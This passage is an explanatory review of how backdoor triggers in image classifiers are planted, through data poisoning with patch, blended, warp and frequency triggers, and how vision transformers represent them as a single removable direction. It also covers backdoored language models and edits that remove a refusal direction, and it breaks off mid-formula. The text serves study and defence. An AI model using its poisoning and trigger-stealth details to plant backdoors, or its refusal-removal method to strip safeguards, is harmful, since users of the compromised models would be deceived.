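# How image classifiers represent backdoor triggers: fixed patches compared with distributed perturbations

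## Backdoors, kinds of trigger, and the parts of a vision model

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and assigns it one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "airplane". A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the network during training. The network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Many papers call a backdoor a trojan.

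Research on backdoors took shape in 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pointed out in *BadNets* that many users have cloud companies train their networks, or download finished models and adapt them. They added that a customer who tests a backdoored model on ordinary images will find nothing wrong with it. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

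The Post-it is a patch trigger, which changes only a small region of the image. Later attackers built distributed triggers, which change pixels across the whole image, usually too faintly for a person to notice. Both kinds work nearly every time, so it is hard to tell from a network's outputs alone whether it handles them in the same way. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside the network and concluded that fixed patches "follow a different internal logic" from faint distributed triggers. Judging that claim requires knowing what each trigger does to the pixels and which parts of a network those pixels reach first.

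### How poisoned training plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, put the trigger on the copies, gave them the labels they wanted the network to output, added them to the training set and trained as usual. The network's design stays the same. Training strengthens any cue that predicts the label, and on the poisoned images the trigger predicts it perfectly.

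The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger, and it can be tiny. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) backdoored a face recognition system with only about 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000 (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*). Karayalçin and colleagues studied models with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and at 1% some of the attacks work only 40 to 70% of the time.

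Three numbers measure how well a backdoor works. In this example, the network has ten classes, the test set has 1,000 images with 100 from each class, and the backdoor's target class is "airplane".

- Without any trigger, the network labels 940 of the 1,000 images correctly. Its clean accuracy (CA) is 94%.
- The tester now puts the trigger on the 900 images that do not show airplanes, and the network labels 873 of them "airplane". The attack success rate (ASR) is 873/900, or 97%.
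- Of the same 900 triggered images, 18 still get their true label. The recovered accuracy (RA) is 2%. The remaining nine get some other wrong label.

Recovered accuracy (RA) is useful when someone tries to remove the backdoor, because a low ASR doesn't show that the network labels triggered images correctly. Suppose an edit to the network leaves 27 of the 900 triggered images labelled "airplane" and 738 labelled correctly. The ASR has dropped to 3% and the RA has risen to 82%, so the network is again classifying most of the images by their content. An edit that made the network label all 900 images "frog" would lower the ASR to zero, but the RA would be only 11%, because 100 of the images show frogs.

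Leaving airplanes out of the count also matters, because a ten-class network with no backdoor would otherwise score about 10% just by recognizing them. The ASR formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes them because it uses the whole test set.

### The eight attacks

BadNets, an attack by Gu and colleagues, pastes the same small pattern onto every poisoned image. On handwritten digits, the pattern was one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner. On traffic signs, it was a square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it.

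TrojanNN also stamps one small pattern on every image, but the attacker computes the pattern instead of drawing it. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), the attacker starts with a trained network, inverts it to generate the trigger, and retrains it on reverse-engineered data so that the trigger produces the wrong output.

Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole second picture into the image. With $x$ for the image and $k$ for the second picture (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise), the triggered image is

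$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x .$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second picture shows through. Chen and colleagues recommend a small $\alpha$ for the training images, which a person might inspect, and a larger one when attacking the trained model, because the attack succeeds more often as $\alpha$ increases.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, rather than an added pattern. Nguyen and Tran draw random offsets on a 4 × 4 grid of control points and interpolate them smoothly across the image, so that each pixel takes its value from a slightly displaced position. The attacker draws this warping field once and uses it for every image. During training, Nguyen and Tran also include correctly labelled images with other, random warps, because without this "noise mode" the network learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp.

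BPP reduces the number of colours in an image. By default, *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) rounds each colour channel to 5 bits, which gives an ordinary 8-bit image 32 levels per channel instead of 256. Rounding alone moves a value by at most about 4 steps out of 255. For example, 100 becomes about 98.7 and 104 becomes about 106.9. Dithering then spreads each rounding error over neighbouring pixels to prevent bands of flat colour.

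SSBA (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*) trains one network to write a short text string into an image as faint noise, and a second network to read the string back out. The noise covers the whole image and differs for every picture, even when the string is the same.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a generator alongside the classifier to produce a new pattern for each image. It also trains the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an image's own pattern succeeded 99.3% of the time. When the pattern came from another image, the classifier still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time.

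FTrojan, introduced in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), inserts middle and high frequencies into the colour channels of each tile of an image. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves of various frequencies and strengths, and *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) uses this representation to inspect poisoned images. A person hardly sees FTrojan's change, although *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) notes that it remains visible in the frequency spectrum.

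### Three axes, and why "static against distributed" mixes them

These triggers differ in where they change the image, whether they insert the same pattern every time, and whether a person can see them.

| Attack | Area changed | Pattern from image to image | To the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Local | Fixed | Visible |
| TrojanNN | Local | Fixed | Visible |
| Blended | Image-wide | Fixed | Visible, less so at low α |
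| WaNet | Image-wide | Input-dependent (one fixed warp) | Faint |
| BPP | Image-wide | Input-dependent (one fixed rounding rule) | Faint |
| SSBA | Image-wide | Input-dependent | Faint |
| Input-Aware | Set by a mask | Input-dependent | Visible |
| FTrojan | Image-wide | Fixed, if the attacker adds constants to the coefficients | Faint |

Several entries need a word of defence.

WaNet applies the same warping field to every image, but the resulting pixel changes vary. Shifting a dark edge by a fraction of a pixel can darken a spot in one image and brighten the same spot in another. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) accordingly lists WaNet and SSBA as dynamic and Blended as static. Blended's pixel change also varies somewhat, because it is $\alpha(k-x)$ and so depends on the image $x$ that it covers. The difference between the two attacks shows when their changes are averaged over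 many images. Blended's average change is $\alpha(k-\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average image, and Hello Kitty is still plainly visible in it. Because warping is linear in the pixel values, WaNet's average change is the warp of $\bar{x}$ minus $\bar{x}$. This is very small, because the average of many photographs is a smooth blur that warping barely alters.

The Input-Aware trigger consists of a pattern and a mask that determines how much of the pattern replaces the image at each pixel. For triggers in general, Nguyen and Tran require the mask's average value to be far below 1. The trigger therefore cannot replace most of the image, but it need not be confined to one spot. Wang and colleagues call the resulting pixel changes "visible" because they are large.

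FTrojan's entry in the middle column depends on how the attack changes the cosine transform coefficients. Because the transform is linear, adding a fixed amount to a fixed coefficient adds the same ripple to every image. Overwriting the coefficient would produce a change that depends on its original value in each image.

The last column rests partly on tests with people. Nguyen and Tran mixed clean and triggered images of traffic signs and asked people to tell them apart. People mistook 38.6% of the WaNet images for clean ones, against 8.7% of the images with patches and 1.4% of the Blended images. Wang and colleagues repeated the test and got 42.0% for WaNet, 4.2% for patches, 2.3% for Blended and 50.7% for their own attack, BPP, which is about what guessing would produce. In each test, the attack that fooled people most often was the researchers' own, but the two tests gave similar results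 for the other attacks. Blended was meant to be stealthy, but people caught it more often than patches in both tests.

Most of these attacks fall into one of two groups. BadNets and TrojanNN are local, fixed and visible, while WaNet, BPP and SSBA are image-wide, input-dependent and faint. If a network treats BadNets differently from WaNet, any of the three properties could be responsible. The contrast that Karayalçin and colleagues draw between "static" and "distributed" triggers therefore combines two properties, because "static" describes whether the trigger repeats across images and "distributed" describes how much of the image it covers. Blended covers the whole image like WaNet but repeats the same trigger like BadNets, which makes it the most useful single case for separating the effects of area and repetition. Input-Aware helps separate input-dependence from faintness, since its trigger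 varies from image to image but is not faint.

Attack names can also be misleading. The "Blended Attack" that Li and colleagues used for comparison is a small white square in the corner, blended in at 10%. This trigger is local, so results about it carry over poorly to the Hello Kitty trigger.

The attacks also differ in how much of the training the attacker controls. In the attacks by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the attacker only adds poisoned images to someone else's training set. In WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the attacker controls the training and adds extra steps to it, such as WaNet's noise mode. Some of what looks like an effect of the trigger may therefore be an effect of the training procedure.

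### The models under study

Karayalçin and colleagues downloaded all their main models from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that includes ready-made backdoored networks. This saved computing time and removed the suspicion that their own training choices had shaped the result. They had models for seven of the eight attacks (all but FTrojan) on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They had six of those seven on CIFAR-10 (all but Input-Aware), and only WaNet, SSBA and TrojanNN on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger pictures. They dropped another attack, which uses low frequencies, because it succeeded less than 5% of the time on the available models.

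The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in 33 of the models. These models averaged 97.7% ASR, 2.1% RA and 82.8% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy varied widely, from 95.4% on CIFAR-10 to 70.7% on Tiny ImageNet, but this reflects the difficulty of the datasets more than the effect of the backdoors.

### Inside a vision transformer

All of these BackdoorBench models are ViT-B/16 vision transformers. The network cuts each image into square patches 16 pixels wide, so an image at the standard input size of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values of each patch into a vector called a token, and the network adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. It then inserts one more token, [CLS], which belongs to no patch. Twelve blocks process the 197 tokens, and a final layer predicts the class from [CLS] alone.

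Each block has two layers. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel (12 in this model). For every token $i$, a head computes weights $a_{ij}$ over all tokens $j$ and collects a weighted sum of what they contain. The second layer, the MLP, is a small network that processes each token separately. Both layers add their output to what is already there. Leaving out a normalization step, a block does this to the vector $h_i$ of token $i$:

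$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_j a_{ij} W h_j , \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{MLP}(h_i),$$

where $W$ is a matrix that each head learns for itself. The running vector $h_i$ is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes back to it by addition.

Only attention moves information between tokens, so a trigger in the corner of the picture can change the predicted class only if attention heads move information about it from the corner tokens to [CLS], directly or through other tokens.

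In their BadNets comparison, Li and colleagues use a 20 × 20 square in the bottom right corner of a 224-pixel image as the trigger. If the square sits flush with the edges, it covers pixel columns 205 to 224, and the last boundary between patches falls after column 208. The square therefore spans two patches across and two down, so it touches 4 of the 196 tokens, about 2%. It covers all of the corner token (256 of the square's 400 pixels), a quarter of each of two neighbours, and 16 pixels of the fourth. Elsewhere in the image, the same square would touch 4, 6 or 9 tokens, depending on how it falls on the grid. The more common 3 × 3 square on a 32-pixel CIFAR image becomes 21 pixels wide when the image is enlarged sevenfold to 224 pixels, and in the corner it also touches 4 tokens.

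A warp can slightly alter all 196 tokens. In practice it alters somewhat fewer, because moving pixels around within a patch of even blue sky changes nothing. BPP likewise changes nothing where the colours already lie on one of the 32 levels. The contrast with the square, which replaces everything in the corner token, is still roughly fifty to one.

### Inside a convolutional network

Much of the older evidence on backdoors comes from convolutional networks, which have no tokens. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The layer's feature maps are called its channels.

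The digit classifier that Gu and colleagues backdoored is small enough to follow by hand. It takes a 28 × 28 pixel image and applies sixteen 5 × 5 filters, producing 16 feature maps of 24 × 24. A pooling step averages neighbouring values, which shrinks the maps to 12 × 12. Thirty-two more filters and another pooling step produce 32 maps of 4 × 4. Two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer, then combine information from the whole image for the first time and produce ten class scores.

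Only one position of the 5 × 5 filter reaches a bright pixel in the extreme corner of the input, so the pixel affects one position per map in the first layer. The same holds at each later step, and at the end of the convolutional part the pixel still affects only one cell of each 4 × 4 grid. The effect of a corner trigger in this network therefore stays in that corner until the fully connected layers. In a vision transformer, the first attention layer could, in principle, spread its effect to every position.

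Larger convolutional networks are less extreme. Both the WaNet and the BPP experiments use a variant of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 groups its layers into blocks, each with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. This is somewhat like a residual stream, although the size of the maps and the number of channels change along the way. By the last blocks, a single position responds to a large part of the image.

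### Features as directions

Finding a trigger inside any of these networks requires some idea of what to look for. The obvious candidate is a neuron, a single number in a layer's output. Most current work on transformers uses directions instead. On this view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, a feature such as "fur" or "curved edge" corresponds to a direction $d_k$ in the space of activations, and the vector at any moment is approximately a weighted sum,

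$$h \approx \sum_k f_k d_k ,$$

where $f_k$ measures how strongly feature $k$ is present. A neuron is the special case in which the direction happens to run along one coordinate axis.

A vector with 768 coordinates has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. Large networks seem to learn more features than that, which they can do by letting the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither neuron represents a single feature. If only one feature is active at a time, projecting the activation onto the three directions identifies it, because the active feature scores 1 and the other two score −0.5. Switching off the second neuron would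 damage two features without cleanly removing either.

Vision transformers appear to behave like this. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. The team and 16 people from outside the field then rated pictures of what activates each direction and each neuron, without knowing which was which. Both groups found the directions easier to interpret at every layer. The researchers also selected the directions and neurons that mattered most for a prediction and measured how much of the network's class score each set reproduced. On the standard vision transformer, the directions reproduced 94.1% of the score and the neurons 61.4%.

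In one of their examples, a direction at the first layer detects L-shaped corners only when the whole corner lies inside one of the model's input patches, not when it is split across two. This matters for patch triggers because early features are closely tied to the patch grid, and the 20-pixel square described above crosses the boundaries between patches.

Individual neurons can sometimes reveal a backdoor. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active if and only if the trigger was present. Multiplying those neurons' input weights by 20 strengthened the attack. After a user had retrained the network on Swedish signs, accuracy on triggered images was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Convolutional networks apply their non-linear step to each neuron separately, which favors features that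 align with individual neurons. The residual stream of a transformer has no such step, and Karayalçin and colleagues give the resulting lack of alignment as a reason to distrust searches for "backdoor neurons" there.

The kind of trigger may also matter. Li and colleagues conjectured, without looking inside the networks, that a few independent neurons are enough for a fixed trigger only because it is so simple, and that triggers that vary from image to image would be less cleanly separated from normal processing. Karayalçin and colleagues test a similar idea using a direction instead of neurons. They define the direction as the average difference between a layer's activations with and without the trigger.

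## Finding the backdoor direction and testing that it causes the behaviour

Karayalçin and colleagues use a method from research on language models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced a language model's refusals to one direction in its activations and showed how to remove such a behaviour by editing the direction out of the weights. The method suits backdoors because an experimenter who knows the trigger can make the same image with and without it, and knows in advance which output should change. A real defender rarely knows the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues present the method as a way to study backdoors rather than as a defence.

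### From paired images to a direction

The procedure starts with a subset $X_s$ of the clean training images. For each image $x$, the experimenter makes a triggered copy $x_t$, runs both through the backdoored network and records the activations $x^l$ and $x_t^l$ at layer $l$. The backdoor direction at that layer is the average difference:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{|X_s|}\sum_{x\in X_s}\left(x_t^l - x^l\right).$$

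Suppose a layer output only two numbers. Image A gives (1, 2) when clean and (4, 5.5) with the trigger, a difference of (3, 3.5). Image B gives (3, 0) and (6, 4.5), a difference of (3, 4.5). The backdoor direction is the average of the two differences, (3, 4).

Averaging the triggered and clean activations separately and then subtracting would give the same vector. The pairs matter because they put the same pictures into both averages. If one group contained more dogs than the other, part of the "backdoor" direction would represent dogs instead of the trigger.

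Karayalçin and colleagues compute two versions of the direction. One uses only the [CLS] token and has 768 numbers. The other concatenates all 197 tokens and has 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers. "Direction" is a loose term for the all-token version, because it contains a separate shift for each position and can move the representation one way at the corner of the image and another way at the centre.

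That freedom makes some all-token results weaker evidence than they appear. Before the first block, each patch token is a linear function of the pixels in its patch, so adding the all-token direction to a clean image's tokens is equivalent to adding the average pixel change to the image. If a trigger adds the same pattern to every image, this simply reinserts the trigger. WaNet's average pixel change is close to zero, so the same operation would do almost nothing. The [CLS] direction doesn't have this problem because [CLS] contains no pixels and can receive information about the trigger only through attention.

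### Steering, and choosing a layer

A direction that separates triggered from clean images might not affect the network's decision, so the next step is to change the activations along that direction. In positive steering, the experimenter adds $r^l$ to the activations at layer $l$ while the network processes clean test images, then counts how many the network assigns to the target class. Negative steering subtracts $r^l$ while the network processes triggered images, and the count is of images assigned to their true class.

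In the two-number example, positive steering moves a new clean image from (2, 1) to (5, 5). Negative steering moves the triggered image B from (6, 4.5) to (3, 0.5), close to its clean value of (3, 0). The small difference remains because the trigger moved B slightly more than the average shift.

Karayalçin and colleagues add or subtract the direction at a strength of 1, one layer at a time. They deliberately tuned neither the strength nor the choice of layers, although steering results often depend heavily on both.

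Each layer has its own direction, so they needed a rule for reporting one result per model. They chose

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r^l}\left[\left(\mathrm{ASR}_{+r^l}+\mathrm{RA}_{-r^l}\right)-\left(\mathrm{ASR}_{+r^{l-1}}+\mathrm{RA}_{-r^{l-1}}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_{+r^l}$ is the success rate of positive steering and $\mathrm{RA}_{-r^l}$ the recovered accuracy under negative steering. The rule selects the layer where the combined effect rises most steeply, which need not be the layer where it is strongest. Say the two rates sum to 8 at layer 4, 70 at layer 5, 105 at layer 6 and 115 at layer 7. The rises are 62, 35 and 10, so the rule picks layer 5, although steering works much better at layer 7. This is sensible for locating the point where the trigger signal arrives, which the layer-by-layer curves of the next section examine in detail. As a measure of how well steering can work,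 it is pessimistic.

### Editing the direction out of the weights

Steering changes the activations during a single run. Weight orthogonalization changes the network itself. Attention and MLP layers write to the residual stream through an output matrix $W$, and the edit stops that matrix from writing anything along the chosen direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{T} W .$$

Here $\hat r$ must have length 1. The product $\hat r^{T}W$ measures how much of the matrix's output lies along $\hat r$ for each input. Multiplying by $\hat r$ turns that amount back into a vector, which the formula subtracts.

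The direction (3, 4) from the example has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Take a small output matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat r^{T}W=(2,\;3),\qquad \hat r\,\hat r^{T}W=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.8\\1.6&2.4\end{pmatrix},$$

$$W_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 0), the original matrix writes (2, 1), which is the sum of (1.2, 1.6), which lies along $\hat r$, and (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to it. The edited matrix writes only (0.8, −0.6). For every input, the edit removes the part of the output along $\hat r$ and leaves the rest unchanged. This removes one of the two dimensions in this example, but only one of 768 in a 768-dimensional residual stream.

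Karayalçin and colleagues apply the edit to the embedding layer and to the output matrices of all twelve attention layers and all twelve MLPs. Any constants the network still adds along $\hat r$ are the same for every picture, so they carry no information about the trigger.

This is a stricter test of the "single direction" idea than all-token steering. The matrices output vectors of 768 numbers, so $\hat r$ must also have 768 numbers, which rules out the concatenated all-token vector. All tokens pass through the same matrices, so one 768-number vector has to work for every position in the image and every layer.

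### Results over 33 models

The averages cover only the 33 of the 48 models whose attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset (models) | [CLS] steering: ASR / RA | All-token steering: ASR / RA | Weight edit: ASR | Weight edit: RA | Weight edit: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12) | 59.3 / 22.8 | 96.5 / 70.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (13) | 62.1 / 19.7 | 87.5 / 39.5 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.0 |
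| Tiny ImageNet (8) | 89.0 / 21.6 | 99.5 / 51.9 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| All (33) | 67.6 / 21.3 | 93.7 / 53.8 | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.0 |

All figures are percentages. In the steering columns, ASR refers to positive steering and RA to negative steering.

Adding the all-token direction to clean images sends 93.7% of them to the target class, almost as many as the real trigger does. Adding the [CLS] direction sends 67.6%. Subtracting the direction works less well in both versions. Subtracting it only from [CLS] leaves the trigger in the other tokens, and later attention layers can copy it back into [CLS].

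The weight edit is far more effective. It cuts the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% but lowers clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. An edit that broke the network would have lowered both sharply, so the direction is clearly linked to the backdoor specifically.

Almost all of the remaining 6.7% ASR comes from the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. After the edit, the 20 models for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet average 0.7%, against 15.9% for the 13 CIFAR-100 models. Karayalçin and colleagues report that the edit pushed the ASR below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, so the Blended models must have kept an ASR above 50% to bring the average to 15.9%. In one of them, the ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, and the model returned just 22.8% of triggered images to their true label.

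Karayalçin and colleagues argue from their steering experiments that a network has to detect Blended's Hello Kitty picture with different features in different places, because each patch of the image contains a different part of the cartoon. Some of those features could then still affect the output after one direction is removed. But the edit did remove Blended from the CIFAR-10 models, so the shape of the trigger can't fully explain Blended's resistance. This resistance isn't typical of fixed triggers either, because the edit almost entirely removed BadNets and TrojanNN.

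The CIFAR-100 averages include no BadNets models because the attack's ASR was below the cut-off at all three poisoning rates (39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8%). The edit still worked on all three models, reducing ASR to 0.3%, 0.0% and 0.0%. So BadNets, the best-known patch trigger, does depend on a single direction on this dataset.

On average, the edited networks classify 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82.0% of clean images. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to the trigger, which hides or distorts some of the picture. This explanation fits small patches like BadNets, where one edited CIFAR-100 model classifies 80.7% of triggered images and 81.8% of clean images correctly. It fits TrojanNN on Tiny ImageNet less well. The edited model classifies 58.4% of triggered images correctly at a poisoning rate of 1% but only 43.7% at a rate of 10%, while clean accuracy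 differs by just two points. If the patch is the same in both cases, it hides the same pixels, so distortion alone cannot explain the 15-point difference.

### Trigger or target class?

When a trigger is present, a backdoored network has to detect the trigger and favour the target class. The difference between triggered and clean activations at layer $l$ includes the effects of both steps, as long as both have happened by that layer.

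A simplified model makes the problem concrete. Suppose that an image of class $y$, on receiving the trigger, gains a trigger feature $t$ and the feature $c_T$ of the target class, and loses the feature $c_y$ of its own class. Averaged over equal numbers of images from the other $K-1$ classes, the direction is

$$r \approx t + c_T - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y\neq T} c_y .$$

With 100 classes, the feature for each lost class has a weight of only 1/99 in $r$, while $t$ and $c_T$ have full weight. Positive steering cannot separate the effects of $t$ and $c_T$, because adding $c_T$ alone would also make the network output the target class. The formula suggests another reason why subtraction recovers so few images in late layers. If the network has already dropped the feature for "fox", subtracting $r$ from a triggered fox removes $t$ and $c_T$ but restores only 1/99 of that feature.

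Karayalçin and colleagues mention this possibility for late layers, where subtracting the direction might prevent the network from choosing the target class at all. The weight edit might do the same, and results in their appendix help check this. They report the target class's recall on clean images (the share of genuine target-class images that the network labels correctly) and its precision (the share of images labelled as the target class that belong to it). If the edit removes only the trigger's effect, recall should stay high.

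The table shows one set of CIFAR-100 models, apparently those with a 5% poisoning rate, before and after the edit.

| Attack | ASR | RA after edit | Clean accuracy | Target-class recall | Target-class precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 → 0.0 | 80.7 | 81.5 → 81.8 | 91 → 70 | 57.6 → 97.2 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 → 0.0 | 55.7 | 83.1 → 81.6 | 90 → 0 | 85.7 → 0.0 |
| Blended | 99.5 → 53.9 | 22.8 | 82.5 → 81.9 | 92 → 81 | 90.2 → 89.0 |
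| WaNet | 75.8 → 0.0 | 69.8 | 71.4 → 70.9 | 75 → 14 | 47.5 → 93.3 |
| SSBA | 98.0 → 0.1 | 73.6 | 82.3 → 82.8 | 89 → 74 | 49.7 → 100 |
| BPP | 98.2 → 0.0 | 64.0 | 71.9 → 71.7 | 73 → 38 | 94.8 → 100 |

The TrojanNN edit destroyed the network's ability to recognize the target class. The network correctly classified 90 of the 100 genuine target-class images before the edit and none afterwards. This loss lowers clean accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, because the target class makes up 1% of the test images. The ASR of zero is weak evidence here, since a network that no longer assigns genuine members to the target class is unlikely to assign triggered images of other classes to it. The RA of 55.7% is also inconclusive, because a network that can no longer predict the target class will predict the next-highest-scoring class instead, which will often be the true one.

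The edits for WaNet and BPP cause the same kind of damage, but less of it. With the edits for BadNets and SSBA, the model still classifies most target-class images correctly, so these edits come closer to removing only the trigger's effect.

Before the edit, the BadNets model labelled about 158 clean images as the target class, but only 91 of them belonged to it. After the edit, it labelled 72 as the target class, 70 of them correctly. The SSBA model's count fell from about 179 to 74. Poisoned training had evidently biased these networks towards the target class even without a trigger, and the edit removed that bias. This would make sense if the direction contained a general bias towards the target class as well as a response to the trigger.

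The edit is more selective on Tiny ImageNet. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it reduces the ASR to below 1% in all three models, while recall falls from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN, from 94% to 90% for SSBA and from 94% to 70% for WaNet. The TrojanNN and SSBA results are the study's best evidence that a direction can represent the trigger itself, because the edit removes the backdoor while the network still recognises the class almost as well as before.

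These results do not differ consistently between patch and distributed triggers. On CIFAR-100, the damage to the target class is total for TrojanNN and moderate for BadNets, which are both patch attacks. It is severe for WaNet and moderate for SSBA, which both use faint, image-wide triggers. TrojanNN's results also differ greatly between the two datasets. One possible reason is the layer that the selection rule chose, since a direction from a later layer would contain more of the target class.

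An experiment with two triggers for the same target class in one network could test whether a backdoor direction represents the trigger or mainly the target class. If removing one trigger's direction left the other trigger working, the direction would represent the trigger. If it disabled both triggers, the direction would mainly represent the target class.

### Why a single direction might be enough

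Karayalçin and colleagues do not find their result surprising, because earlier work had found linear directions for many concepts in transformers. Research on convolutional networks may explain how training produces such a simple backdoor. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blended and WaNet. In each case the network learned the backdoor within about the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) and learned the ordinary task much more slowly.

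They then separated the two stages. They trained a network on data poisoned with BadNets for 10 epochs and on clean data alone for another 100. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the ASR stayed at 100%. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights after the backdoor stage, $\theta_c$ the weights after the clean stage, and $f(x_b;\theta)$ the output for a triggered image. For modest changes in the weights,

$$f(x_b;\theta_c) \approx f(x_b;\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b;\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

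The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ is the direction in which changing the weights would affect the backdoor most. If clean training moves the weights at right angles to it, the last term is zero and the backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues measured angles between about 71 and 79 degrees in these runs and treat 70 degrees as close enough to a right angle in a large network. This standard is loose, since the cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34 and the cosine of a right angle is 0.

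Their other property, linearity, is more closely related to the backdoor direction. They propose that the link between triggered inputs and the target output is nearly linear, so a single flat boundary separates the backdoor's region from that of normal behaviour. A flat boundary has one direction at right angles to it, and moving far enough along that direction crosses it. Positive steering moves a vision transformer's activations in the same way.

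The match is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues measured right angles between changes to the weights, whereas $r$ is a direction among activations, and ResNet-18 is a different kind of network. They also compared 14 attacks and 12 defences, and found that the defences were most likely to fail against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. An attacker can deliberately lower either one. For example, changing how the poisoned labels are assigned makes patch attacks less orthogonal. The single direction may therefore result partly from the standard attacks used in public benchmarks.

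Activation-based defences offer some indirect support for treating the two kinds of trigger alike. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, 2025) reports one technique that works against BadNets and TrojanNN patches, Blended and WaNet, and natural triggers such as sunglasses or a tattoo on a face. However, the same defence could work against triggers that rely on different mechanisms.

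### What a direction leaves out

A direction summarizes the trigger's effect at one layer but does not identify which parts of the network detect the trigger, carry the signal or turn it into a class prediction. Researchers have begun to separate these roles in language models with sparse autoencoders, the kind of learned dictionary that Kim and colleagues trained for vision transformers.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, then looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They tested each candidate feature by switching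 it off on triggered prompts and adding it to clean ones.

Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had no control over the output. This was often true of features in the attention and MLP outputs, whereas some features in the residual stream did control the behaviour. At layer 15 of the larger model, the best detector for each trigger had an F1 score of 0.946 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). At best, steering switched 95% of clean prompts to French but only 7% to German. Switching features off lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts by 38 percentage points and the rate of German by 2. Antoun and colleagues suspect that German is harder to steer because it made up less than 1% of the training data.

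In image classifiers, good separation between triggered and clean activations is weak evidence that a direction causes the backdoor behaviour until someone tests it by intervening. The direction found by Karayalçin and colleagues passes that test. But a single average can combine a feature that detects the trigger with others that carry the signal or produce the class, and removing the whole average does not show which of them mattered.

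Earlier work that Antoun and colleagues summarize traced the French backdoor as a circuit, a chain of components that together produce the behaviour. Early attention heads gather the trigger words into the last position of the prompt. The signal travels through the middle layers along directions that ordinary tests for "French" miss, and the last MLP converts it into French words. The backdoor reuses the model's existing machinery for French. Corrupting the whole pathway therefore disables the trigger but also harms normal abilities, much as the weight edit on CIFAR-100 disabled both TrojanNN and its target class.

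There is a further gap in the paired-image method. It runs clean and triggered images through the backdoored network, but not through a clean one. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, use all four combinations in language models that classify text. Let $g$ be the model's score for the target class minus its score for the true class. With C for clean and P for poisoned models, and subscripts for clean ($c$) and triggered ($t$) inputs, they split the total change as

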